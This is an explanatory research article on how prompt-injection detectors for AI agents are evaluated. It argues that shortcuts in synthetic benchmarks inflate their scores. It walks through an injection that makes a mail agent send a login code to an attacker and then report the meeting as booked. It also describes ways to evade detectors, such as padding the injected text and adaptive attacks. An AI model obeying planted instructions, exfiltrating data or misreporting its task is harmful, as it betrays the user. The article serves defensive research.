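# How Hand-Built Attack Datasets Overstate the Separation Between Benign and Malicious Agent Behavior

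## Agents, defenses and what it means for attacks to be separable

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as mail, files, a browser or a payment service. Much of what it reads comes from people the user has never met. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in this content so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses, and they usually test them on attacks they wrote themselves or had a language model write. In many of these tests, the defense separates attacks from harmless cases almost perfectly. Whether it would do as well on other attacks depends partly on how the researchers built the test.

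### A mail task and an attack on it

Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to read a supplier's latest message and put the proposed meeting into the calendar. The assistant works in a loop: the model picks a tool and its arguments, software runs the tool, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model picks again. The recorded sequence of calls, arguments and results is the trace. With an injection in the mail, it might run like this:

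1. The agent searches the inbox for the supplier's name and gets two messages.
2. It opens the newer one, which proposes a time. Further down, text from the attacker asks the assistant to find a login code in the inbox and mail it to an outside address.
3. It searches the inbox for the code.
4. It mails the code to the outside address.
5. It creates the calendar event and tells the user that the meeting is booked.

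The injection enters at step 2, in the result of a call the user wanted. The harm comes at step 4, when the code leaves the mailbox. The user still gets the meeting and may not notice the attack.

The model can go wrong here because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results are all in one stretch of text, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. Separators mark where each begins, but nothing forces the model to give them different authority.

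Sending mail is also normal for this agent. Step 4 is malicious because of the recipient and because the user never asked for it. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a collection of synthetic traces with a label on every step, therefore supplies the user's employer and contacts with each trace. Without those, a detector could not tell forwarding mail to a colleague from theft.

### What a defense can inspect

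A defense can check the incoming text, here the message at step 2, before it reaches the model. It can also examine the model's activations, the numbers computed internally as the model processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, use the activations from just before the agent's next reply begins. This adds little computation because the model produces those activations anyway.

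When several agents share a job, defenses can also examine the messages between them. *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) describes a chain in which one agent queries a database, another compresses the result and another uploads it to an outside server. Each action looks ordinary on its own. Finally, defenses can examine the trace itself. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) records only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls as they pass through a gateway, because operators often cannot see an agent's prompts or reasoning.

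Where a detector looks affects what it detects, so two detectors with the same score may be detecting different things. A text filter processes the injection whether or not the agent obeys it, but the tool calls may show nothing unusual if the agent ignores it. *AgentDrift* has 1,500 traces in which the agent reads an injection and refuses, and its default scoring counts them as negatives. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of detection from internal signals, reports results separately for successful and failed attacks for a similar reason.

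The main kinds of defense are these:

- Prompting defenses put delimiters around untrusted text, or repeat the user's request after it.
- Training defenses fine-tune the model to ignore instructions that arrive inside data.
- Detectors score an input, a message or a trace as benign or malicious, and the system blocks or double-checks what they flag.
- Restrictions limit what untrusted data may trigger, for instance by fixing the list of permitted tools before the agent opens any mail.

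In the example, restricting the agent to reading mail and writing to the calendar would stop step 4. If the user had also asked for a reply to the supplier, limiting the agent to the tools it needs would not stop step 4, because the agent would need to send mail.

### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Two benchmarks from 2024 supply many of the attacks in this literature. For *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built four simulated environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud drive, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Each has tools that read and change its data. They wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and paired every task with every goal in the same environment, which gives 629 security cases. One of the workspace goals is to email a security code to the attacker. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports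 that there are now over 900 combinations.

Placeholders in the data mark where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Each user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, so Debenedetti and colleagues can put the injection where the agent will look. After the run, ordinary code checks the environment's state to see whether the email was sent or the money transferred. They avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

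AgentDojo measures three things. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything harmful. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. This success rate varies considerably with the wording of the attack. Against GPT-4o, Debenedetti and colleagues measured 45.8% when the attack text addressed "the model" and 23.7% when the same text called it Claude. They intended others to add attacks to AgentDojo, and argued against using a fixed attack set, which is chosen in advance and not adapted to the defense.

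Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) used a simpler method in *InjecAgent*. They had GPT-4 draft 17 user cases, each built around a different tool that returns outside content, and 62 attacker instructions, then corrected both by hand. About 30% of the drafted attacker instructions lacked details that the tool needed. Pairing every user case with every attacker instruction gives 1,054 test cases. Each test starts with a tool result that already contains the injection, as if the agent had just made the right call, so the agent does no initial planning and is judged on what it does next. The 30 instructions that cause direct harm succeed if the agent calls the harmful tool, while the 32 that steal data succeed only if it fetches the data and then sends it, with GPT-4 simulating the tool's response in between. GPT-4 as an agent followed the injections in 24% of valid cases, and in 47% when they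 were preceded by a fixed line telling it to disregard earlier instructions.

Pairing each task with many attacker goals makes a benchmark look more varied than it is. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases contain 62 distinct attacker goals, and the original AgentDojo's 629 cases contain 27.

Neither benchmark was designed to supply the labeled traces needed to build a trace detector, so developers usually run agents on the benchmark and record them. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a defense that works from execution records, ran seven agents on the native tasks of AgentDojo and a similar benchmark and obtained 126 benign traces and 544 attack traces. The paper describes this as covering too little of what real users do. It therefore generated further user tasks, ending with 3,299 benign traces and 2,081 attack traces.

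### Why researchers write the attacks themselves

Real injections are scarce in the places researchers can search. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrasings and confirmed 12,075 instances. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Site operators had placed about four fifths of the instances in the main crawl, some of them to detect AI bots or protect content, so many were not attacks on a user.

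Google scanned the public web in a similar way and found that the attempts it judged malicious were not very sophisticated, though their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Both scans started from phrases that people already associate with injections, and neither had access to private mailboxes, so they provide little evidence about careful attacks on a company's agent.

Traces from deployed agents exist, but their owners keep them private. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures, draws on safety audits of office agents and releases reconstructed cases without the internal logs. Access alone would not be enough, because the logs are unlabeled. *TRACE* (2026), which concerns ordinary agent errors rather than attacks, cites confidentiality and the lack of annotations in production logs as reasons for simulating its data. Labeling data from the web proved laborious.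 After review, Khodayari and colleagues rejected more than half of the 27,860 matches in the main crawl, many of which were tutorials, documentation or news about injections.

Generating data removes the labeling problem because researchers choose the label before the model writes the trace. Pinjari and Saint-Germain asked an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, for a trace of a given category, and a single call returned the whole trace with its step labels. Because the request that sets the label also shapes the text, it can introduce unintended differences between categories.

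### The measures

Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags, the false-positive rate is the share of benign cases it flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are attacks. Two published studies show the range of results. In *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers, including a recurrent neural network (LSTM), on short texts. Del Rosario fine-tuned a language model on security data and gave it 30 traces to judge.

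| Detector | Attacks flagged | Attacks not flagged | Benign flagged | Benign not flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaheer and colleagues, LSTM | 19,941 | 102 | 28 | 20,015 | 99.5% | 0.14% | 99.9% |
| Del Rosario, language model | 9 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 60% | 66.7% | 47.4% |

Unlike these three measures, AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random benign case, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Del Rosario's model could answer "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious", and the table counts only "malicious" as a flag. The model called the other eleven traces suspicious and none benign. Fifteen attacks and fifteen benign traces make 225 pairs. The attack got the worse verdict in 45 of them, the benign trace did in 60, and 120 were ties. The AUROC is therefore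 (45 + 120/2) / 225, or 0.47. Although the model's recall was 60%, it ranked attacks above benign traces no better than chance on these 30 traces.

The attack success rate measures the agent together with its defenses, not a detector alone. Studies also calculate it with different denominators. AgentDojo divides by all security cases, while InjecAgent's main rate excludes runs in which the agent produced unusable output, which raises the rate for weak models.

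### Separability

Separability is how well a given set of features distinguishes benign from malicious cases drawn from stated distributions. In symbols, let A be a random attack, B a random benign case, φ the features and s the score computed from them. Leaving ties aside,

AUROC = Pr[ s(φ(A)) > s(φ(B)) ].

The measured separation can change if A or B comes from a different source, or if φ records different information, even when people still describe the attacks as the same.

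In the mail example, whether the attack is separable depends on which features φ keeps. If φ keeps only the names of the tools in order, the hijacked trace is identical to that of a user who wanted a second search and a message sent, so no classifier can tell them apart. If φ also keeps the recipient's domain, the two can be separated, unless the user has a legitimate reason to email an outside address.

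The choice of benign cases matters as much. Kale and Vishwanath trained probes on AgentDojo runs and found a median AUROC of 0.99 when the benign cases were other moments of attacked runs. The median fell to 0.87 when the benign cases were the same moment of the same task without the injection.

### What a cluster plot can show

Papers often support a claim of separability with a two-dimensional plot of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together. A projection method reduces the hundreds of numbers in each embedding to two, and the plot shows the attacks in one cluster and the benign cases in another.

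t-SNE, a widely used plotting method, turns the distances around each point into probabilities of being neighbors, then arranges the points on the page so that their neighbor probabilities there are similar. Well-separated groups tend to appear as separate clouds, but barely separated groups can too. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the result unchanged. A large constant makes all points almost equally far apart, yet a plot that had two clean clouds still has them. The order of neighbors also stays the same, so the grouping may be real, but the plot doesn't show how wide the gap between the groups is.

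A plot can show that two sets of texts differ without showing what the difference is. Shaheer and colleagues took their attacks from a prompt-hacking contest and their benign texts from sentences in a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia. Their t-SNE plot shows two fairly distinct clusters. But contest entries and encyclopedia sentences differ in purpose, grammar and vocabulary ("please" and "translate" were among the most common words in the attacks), so the clusters would look much the same if the contestants had typed harmless requests.

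Another limitation of plotting a detector's own last layer is that the layer was trained to separate the labels, so the plot mostly repeats the accuracy figures. *AlignSentinel* (2026) offers such a plot as further validation of its detector.

Readers can take a clean plot, or an AUROC near 1, for any of four claims.

The narrowest claim of separability is that the benign and malicious classes separate in this sample. Shaheer and colleagues established this claim using test texts from the same two sources as their training texts.

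A broader claim is that benign and malicious behavior are separable on data from a new source, where both distributions change. Testing this requires data from a source that contributed nothing to training, so a random split of one collection cannot test it.

Another claim is that a detector is usable at real attack rates. Recall, false-positive rate and AUROC treat each class separately, so they don't depend on the proportion of attacks, but precision does. The LSTM's 99.9% precision was measured on a test set that was half attacks. If one text in a thousand were an attack, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 42%.

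The last claim is that the classes remain separable when the attacker chooses the cases. In that setting, no fixed distribution of attacks exists to sample from, because the attacker searches for attacks that the detector scores as harmless and the agent still obeys. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defenses, although most had shown rates near zero in their original evaluations.

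## How the construction of a dataset creates separation

A classifier trained on labeled traces will use any feature that predicts the label, including features that come from how the researchers collected the data. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being part of what makes behavior malicious. If every attack in a collection sends data to the same made-up company, the company's name is a shortcut. Test cases usually come from the same collection as training cases, so the shortcut works on them too.

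### What a single cue is worth

Suppose half of the test cases are attacks, and a phrase appears in 95% of the attacks and 2% of the benign cases. A rule that flags every case with the phrase correctly classifies 95% of the attacks and 98% of the benign cases, so its accuracy is 96.5%.

To get the AUROC, draw one attack and one benign case at random. The attack has the phrase and the benign case lacks it with probability 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. Both have it or both lack it with probability 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.068, and these ties count half. The AUROC is 0.931 + 0.034 = 0.965. For a cue that appears in a share p of attacks and a share q of benign cases, the same calculation gives

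AUROC = 1/2 + (p − q)/2.

If another team writes attacks with the same goals but different wording, the phrase might appear in only 2% of them. Then p equals q and the AUROC is 0.5. Recall falls from 95% to 2%, but the false-positive rate stays at 2%, so an operator who watches only the false alarms would see no change.

### Attacks from one place, benign cases from another

The easiest way to get both classes is to take attacks from one collection and harmless texts from another, as Shaheer and colleagues did with contest entries and encyclopedia sentences. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, also takes most of its injections from three injection datasets and most of its benign prompts from four collections of ordinary instructions to chatbots. GPT-4o mini paraphrased every benign prompt, but paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning, so any difference in subject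 matter remains.

If every source holds only one class, knowing the source is enough to know the label. Write S for the source of a case and g(S) for the class that source holds. Suppose a classifier guesses the source correctly with accuracy a, and we label each case with the class of the guessed source. Whenever the guess is right, the label is right. When the guess is wrong, the label is still right if the two sources hold the same class. With r for the share of wrong guesses that stay within the class,

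label accuracy = a + (1 − a)·r ≥ a.

If each source in a dataset supplies only benign or only malicious cases, a classifier can label most cases correctly by identifying their source. One that identifies the source 90% of the time, and mistakes it for another source of the same class in half of the remaining cases, labels 95% of cases correctly. It could identify the source from punctuation, line breaks or length.

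Sources that hold both classes weaken the shortcut. If source s supplies a share w of the data and a share m of its cases are malicious, someone who knows only the source does best by answering with its majority class, and is right with probability

Σ w·max(m, 1 − m), summed over the sources.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) lists the composition of the datasets in a study of malicious-prompt classifiers. All 9,998 cases from LLMail-Inject and all 1,054 from InjecAgent are malicious, while all 1,000 from SoftAge, a prompt-engineering set, are benign. Two other sets are mixed. Qualifire has 5,000 cases, of which 40% are malicious, and Jayavibhav has 10,000, of which 49.7% are malicious. If we pooled just these five sets, guessing each case's label from its source alone would be 74% accurate, compared with 67% for always answering "malicious". Without the two mixed sets, guessing from the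 source would be 100% accurate.

A dataset with both benign and malicious examples can still combine sources that each contribute only one class, so its composition has to be checked source by source. For example, Qualifire contains benign texts, but PIDS-Bench took only injections from it.

Separation can also come from the model that ran the agent. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) uses recorded AgentDojo runs from five models, keeping 2,294 compromised and 392 benign traces. One version of GPT-4o supplied 81.3% of the compromised traces. A detector could score better by recognizing how that model uses tools, so the paper also computes results with the compromised traces reweighted to match the mix of models among the benign ones.

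Even data cleaning can create separation between the classes. Abbasi and colleagues dropped runs with fewer than two tool calls, which removed 236 of 628 benign runs but only 70 of 2,364 compromised ones. In the remaining traces, length alone distinguished compromised runs from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.675.

### Attack templates

Inserting attacks into existing benign texts avoids the problem of different sources, because each attack then has a benign original. But the inserted text may always be the same. For two of its long-document test sets, *PIShield* (2025), a detector that uses a model's internal features, inserted one hand-written form of instruction at random positions, three times per document. The random positions keep a detector from relying on location, but it can still rely on the fixed wording, which the repetition makes easier to find.

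AgentDojo has the same weakness. Abbasi and colleagues found that at least one of five fixed strings from its attack templates appears in 99.6% of compromised traces and in no benign trace. A rule that flags any trace containing one of these strings has an AUROC of 0.998, which is what the formula above gives for p = 0.996 and q = 0.

That rule detects an injection whether or not the agent obeyed it. The same strings appear in 94.7% of the traces of failed attacks, so by the formula, the rule would rank successful attacks above failed ones with an AUROC of only about 0.52. A trace detector that scores 0.99 on compromised and benign AgentDojo runs may therefore have learned nothing about hijacked behavior.

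When a dataset has few attacker goals, its attacks also share details. AgentDojo uses one attacker account per application, so all the banking attacks use the same bank account. Kale and Vishwanath acknowledge that their improved probe may partly recognize these strings. Its median AUROC for distinguishing attacks from the same moments without the injection was 0.98 in applications it had trained on. The median was still 0.92 in new applications, which share none of the strings, so the strings cannot explain all of the detection.

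### AgentDrift's audit of itself

AgentDrift is the best-documented case of a generator leaving unintended differences between categories, because Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured and published the regularities in their own data.

The dataset contains 12,536 generated traces across email, banking, web, coding and medical settings. Of these, 4,000 are benign, 5,536 are successful attacks, 1,500 are attacks that the agent refuses, and 1,500 are hard negatives, which are harmless cases that share surface features with attacks. The successful attacks follow three patterns. In a full hijack, every step after the injection serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, the agent follows the attacker for one or two steps, then detects the hijack and returns to the user's task. In a delayed execution, the agent continues the user's task and takes a single hijacked step later.

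Each category and pattern had its own prompt, containing the labeling rule and one worked example. A program then rejected traces with missing fields, labels that broke the category's basic rules, or tools that didn't exist in that setting. In a manual review of 1,200 traces, 99.6% had correct labels. The audit still found several shortcuts, which correct labels don't prevent.

The model copied details from the worked examples. Of the 7,036 tool results that contain an injection, 28.9% contain an address at one fictitious domain, while the next most common domains account for under 2% each. Of the hard negatives, 75.3% mention the sum of $5,000 and 75.9% mention an audit address at the user's own company. A check for duplicates would have missed this repetition, since 99.7% of the injected tool results are unique as whole strings.

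The names of users and companies also predicted the label. All the categories in a setting were supposed to draw the user, company and contacts from one pool of 50 fictional identities. But the six generation jobs for each setting were launched at the same time, and jobs that started before the pool had been saved each made their own. As a result, the dataset had 1,141 distinct identities, most of them used in a single category. Only the email jobs started late enough to share a pool.

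To measure the effect, Pinjari and Saint-Germain built a lookup that ignores what the agent did. For each test trace, it finds the training traces with the same user, company and contacts and predicts their most common category, or "benign" if none match.

| Setting | Distinct identities | Lookup accuracy, attacked or not |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 47 | 47.7% |
| Banking | 287 | 96.9% |
| Web | 271 | 93.3% |
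| Coding | 271 | 96.2% |
| Medical | 293 | 98.2% |
| All test traces | 1,141 | 86.1% |

A classifier that always answers "not attacked" would be right on 55.8% of the test traces. The email setting is an unplanned control. The same generator wrote it with the same prompts, but its categories share identities, so the identity lookup fails there. The tasks don't reveal the category in this way either, because 248 of the 250 task templates occur in all four categories.

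These figures show that detectors could have used identity as a shortcut, but not that any did. Pinjari and Saint-Germain say that the text embeddings in *DriftNet*, a detector they trained on this data, could carry the leaked names. However, Abbasi and colleagues found that their own detectors performed only slightly worse on identities they had not seen.

The attacks were also less varied than planned. They were meant to cover six families of attacker goals, such as stealing data, causing direct damage or corrupting the agent's reasoning. Sending something to an outside address should be typical of data theft and uncommon in most of the other families, but it happened in 57% of the data-theft attacks and in 47% to 54% of the attacks in each of the other five families. The model had mostly written variations on one attack, so good results on all six families don't show that a detector can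 handle six kinds of attack. Pinjari and Saint-Germain advise against using the family tags as classification targets.

### Why a weak baseline did not clear AgentDrift

To check that shortcuts could not solve the benchmark, Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a deliberately crude classifier on six features: four counts (steps, outside recipients, suspicious keywords, and calls to tools that send or change things) and two yes-or-no features (whether there was any outside recipient and whether there was any outside web address). The classifier caught 55.4% of the attacks, with an AUROC of 0.734. It caught 88.0% of the full hijacks but only 8.2% of the partial hijacks and 23.1% of the delayed executions.

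The keywords were little help because the harmless classes were built to contain them. At least one appears in 97.3% of hard negatives and 94.7% of refused attacks, but in only 71.0% of successful attacks. About a fifth of the successful attacks have no suspicious keyword, outside recipient or outside address. The paper concludes that detecting nearly half of the attacks requires a model of the sequence of behavior.

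That conclusion doesn't hold, because the crude baseline's failure came from the six features chosen for it. Abbasi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the words and two-word phrases in each trace, giving less weight to those found in many traces. This classifier ignores the order of the steps, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the test set of attacks, benign traces and hard negatives. At a threshold chosen on the training data, it detected 76.3% of the attacks and flagged none of the 825 harmless traces.

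In the word classifier's weights, the strongest sign of a harmless trace was the token "2026". It appears in 74.2% of benign training traces and 84.8% of refused attacks, but in only 4.6% of successful attacks and none of the hard negatives. By the formula, calling a trace an attack when the token is missing would give an AUROC of about 0.85 against benign traces and slightly below 0.5 against hard negatives. The year a trace mentions has nothing to do with whether someone hijacked the agent. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had argued that style would not separate the classes because one model wrote all the traces, but the model wrote each category in a different style.

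Abbasi and colleagues then tried removing the cues. They masked the text of the identities, replaced the names with placeholders and, separately, deleted all digits, including "2026". None of these changes moved the AUROC by more than 0.001. So many other phrases differ between the categories that the classifier could tell them apart without the removed cues.

### Length and position

Adding an injection makes a text longer, and generated attacks can differ in length elsewhere too. In AgentDrift, tool results average 88 characters, while those with an injection average 189. Yet Abbasi and colleagues found that a short average result was the strongest sign of an attack in a classifier that used ten simple behavioral features. Even the harmless steps of attacked traces had short results, which suggests that the generator wrote less in each step when asked for an attack. In AgentDojo, compromised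 traces have slightly longer results on average, so a rule about result length learned on one benchmark would get the direction wrong on the other.

Attackers can exploit this cue because they write some of the text. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the injected result in each attacked AgentDrift trace, recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for a logistic regression on tool counts and behavioral features, and from 68.2% to zero for a small recurrent network. They did not test whether an agent would still obey the padded injections.

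Position in the conversation creates separation when the harmless examples are taken from other moments of the attacked runs. For that comparison, Kale and Vishwanath also fitted a classifier to seven numbers that can be computed without access to the model, four for position in the conversation and three for text length. On applications it had trained on, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes. The four position numbers alone gave 0.80 to 0.86.

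The seven numbers still gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96 on held-out applications. Holding out an application doesn't remove this shortcut, because AgentDojo places injections similarly in all of them. Comparing each attack with the same moment of the same task without the injection removed most of the shortcut, and the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. When harmless text of similar length replaced the injection in the comparison run, the AUROC was 0.59 to 0.65.

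The position of the injection also varies little in AgentDrift. It comes at step 3 in 2,850 of the 3,136 full hijacks, and at step 2 in all but ten of the other 3,900 traces that contain an injection. A detector that looks for anomalies at step 2 or 3 would do well on this dataset but could miss an injection at step 30 of a long session.

In the most extreme case, length determines the label. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied probes on a model that operates websites, using 80 recorded tasks with and without injections. For injections placed in the page's text or in a tool's result, they fitted a classifier to four numbers: the step number, the length of the task, the length of the prompt, and the difference in length from the clean version of the same step. The classifier's AUROC was 1.000, while the probes reached 0.705 and 0.771.

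The last of the four numbers, the length difference, explains the perfect score because it is zero in every clean case and positive in every attack. No deployed detector could calculate it, because a real conversation has no clean copy to compare with. The probes did much worse than this classifier, so they can't have been making full use of the length difference. But the perfect score shows that the label in this dataset means "someone added text here", so a good score from a probe would not have been evidence that it recognizes malicious content.

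### The 1999 DARPA data

Network security had the same problem earlier. In 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, released simulated network traffic with labeled attacks for testing intrusion detectors. The laboratory simulated the traffic because real traffic contains private mail and passwords, and researchers now generate agent traces for much the same reason.

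Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, noticed that one of their own detectors was catching many attacks by their time-to-live value, a counter that routers lower when they forward a packet. The value was one lower in the hostile packets than in the background traffic. They attributed the difference to the simulation's use of different physical machines for attacks and background traffic, even when both appeared to come from the same address.

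To test how much a detector could gain from such artifacts, they wrote one that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It checks one byte of each packet that opens a connection, records which values occur in a week without attacks, and then raises an alarm at any other value. Using the third byte of the sender's address, it detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The best four of the 18 systems in the original evaluation had detected between 40% and 55%.

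When Mahoney and Chan then mixed in real traffic from a university server, the same detector found no attacks. A version that used the time-to-live value went from finding 24 attacks with 4 false alarms to finding 5 with 43. The simulated background had been too regular. It contained 29 client addresses and 9 time-to-live values, compared with 24,924 and 177 in the real traffic, so almost any new value looked like an attack. The new figures show that the detector's success depended on the simulated background. The university server was a different kind of site from the simulated air force base, however, so they don't show how well the detector would have done on the base's real network.

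Six years after these findings, *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) still described the data as widely used despite its known artifacts.

### An audit to run before trusting a plot

Recoloring the points in a cluster plot by source, template, generator, length or number of steps, instead of by label, makes the plot more informative. If one of these properties matches the clusters as well as the label does, the plot gives no reason to prefer the label as the explanation. A plot can hide cues that a classifier would find, so four numerical checks should follow.

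A one-feature rule classifies examples by a single simple feature, such as length, number of steps, position or the presence of particular strings. The evaluator chooses the strings and the direction of each rule on the training data, then computes the AUROC of each feature alone on the test data. If a rule scores close to the detector, the test can't show whether the detector relies on the same feature or has learned something more. Low scores rule out only the features tried, as AgentDrift's crude baseline demonstrated, so the check should also include a classifier trained on word counts from the full text.

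A feature can separate attacks from benign traces well without being a shortcut. In AgentDrift, 53.7% of successful attacks and 10.0% of benign traces send something to an outside recipient, which alone gives an AUROC of about 0.72. Sending data outside is part of the harm in many thefts, so a detector should probably use this feature. A useful test for a shortcut is whether an attacker could change the feature and still reach the same goal, as they could with the year, the template phrase and the padding.

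A lookup tests whether fields that should not determine the label, such as the user, company, task, date or agent model, predict it anyway. For each test case, it predicts the most common label among training cases with the same value. If this is much more accurate than always predicting the most common label overall, the random split allows a detector to succeed by memorizing. Sharing the values between classes can fix this, as can keeping each value on one side of the split and retraining. A small gap in accuracy is weaker evidence against memorization than it seems, because a lookup needs exact matches. A lookup by user treats two users at the same company as unrelated, even if the company's name reveals the label.

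A source classifier predicts which collection, template or generator each case came from. If each source contains only benign or only malicious cases, each prediction also implies a label. When those labels are highly accurate, a detector's accuracy on the same data is little evidence that it recognizes attacks, because it could score well by recognizing sources. The source classifier may be relying on the sources' style or on real differences between attacks and harmless text, and no analysis of that dataset can fully separate the two. Separating them requires sources that contain both classes.

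Low accuracy at naming the source doesn't rule out that the source reveals the label either, because a is only a lower bound on label accuracy. With five benign and five malicious collections of equal size, a classifier that labels every case correctly but guesses among the five collections in that class names the source only 20% of the time. The figure to report is the label accuracy after converting each predicted source to its label.

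**Masking** means replacing names, addresses, dates, amounts and template phrases with placeholders, then retraining the detector and testing it again. Without retraining, the detector may fail only because the placeholders are unfamiliar. The placeholders should preserve the information the task needs. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend distinguishing the user, a known contact, an address inside the company and an address outside it, since deleting all addresses would also delete the evidence of theft. If performance drops, the detector was relying on something in the masked text. A detector that performs as well as before may have switched to other cues, as the word classifier did on AgentDrift.

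A stricter form of masking for traces keeps only the steps before the injection and cuts the benign traces to the same distribution of lengths. Nothing malicious has happened in those steps, so if researchers assigned attacks to tasks and users at random, any AUROC reliably above 0.5 must come from how they built the data.

When a check finds a shortcut, the result can still stand with a narrower description. Li and colleagues suggest saying that a probe distinguishes clean cases from this kind of injection on this split. If four simple numbers work at least as well as the probe, they rule out saying that the probe detects malicious content.

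## Testing a detector on sources and tools it has not seen

An audit finds only the shortcuts that someone thinks to look for. Evaluators can also test a detector on data where the shortcuts from training are unlikely to work, without knowing what those shortcuts are. How much they learn from the test depends on what they keep out of the training data, such as a source or a tool.

### Four kinds of split

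A random split shuffles all the cases and sets some aside for testing. The test cases are new, but the training set contains other cases with the same tasks, users, templates, tools and sources. Five-fold cross-validation repeats this by dividing the data into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four.

A task-disjoint split puts all runs of a task in the same set, either training or test. If the test set contains the supplier-meeting task from the first section, the training set contains no run of that task, with or without an attack. The two sets usually still share the same tools, attack templates and generator.

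A leave-one-dataset-out test trains the detector on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The test cases then come from different authors than the training cases and usually differ in format and style. The test is weaker when two datasets are closely related, because the detector can train on one and learn shortcuts that also work on the other.

A cross-benchmark test trains a detector on one benchmark and tests it on another. For trace detectors, switching benchmarks can simultaneously change the tools, the agents, how attacks reach the agents, and what counts as a successful attack. The detector also learns from only one source, so its training data provides no basis for separating features specific to that source from general features of attacks.

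These splits are ordered from mildest to most severe, but a split is hard for a given detector only if it changes the features the detector uses.

### New tasks

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) measured how much a random split can inflate a detector's scores. The detector, which other researchers call MCPShield, classifies a session after it ends. Zavrak trained it on RAS-Eval, a benchmark of 80 tasks, with 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. One version used only metadata: the name of each tool, a number computed from its arguments, and the length of its response. Another used embeddings of the arguments and responses.

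| Features | AUROC, random split | AUROC, task-disjoint split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 25.8 points |
| Embeddings of content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 10.1 points |

Zavrak attributes the difference to memorized tasks. Different tasks use different tools, so the metadata can identify the task. The labels of that task's training sessions then help predict the labels of its test sessions. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because 0.640 is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.106.

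A detector tested on a task-disjoint split can still use other shortcuts. All the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval come from one agent model, while the benign sessions come from eight. Zavrak could not identify that model among the benign sessions from metadata, but acknowledges that embeddings of its responses might make this possible. The score of 0.891 could therefore partly reflect the model's writing style.

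### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* applies leave-one-dataset-out testing to probes. Fomin collected 18 datasets with 105,000 inputs, 47% of them malicious. The malicious ones include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training), attempts to extract a secret password, and indirect injections in emails, tables and tool results. Most are single inputs rather than traces of an agent at work. Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, leaving 17 rounds of testing.

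The main detector is a logistic regression on the last-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message.

| Test of the Llama-3.1-8B probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.996 |
| Official test sets of six datasets | 0.997 |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | 0.912 |

The official test sets did not reveal the problem, because the probe had trained on other texts from the same six datasets. In cross-validation, the probe ranked a benign input above an attack in 0.4% of pairs. When the test dataset was left out of training, it did so in 8.8%. Fomin repeated the comparison on three other models. Each had an AUROC above 0.99 in cross-validation, and leaving the test dataset out lowered it by 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

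Results varied widely between datasets and models. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe flagged 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks without having trained on InjecAgent, but only 71.4% of the email attacks in LLMail-Inject and 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. With the same procedure, the Qwen-3.5-2B probe flagged none of the InjecAgent attacks. Testing only the Llama probe on InjecAgent would have made the method look much more reliable than the other results suggest.

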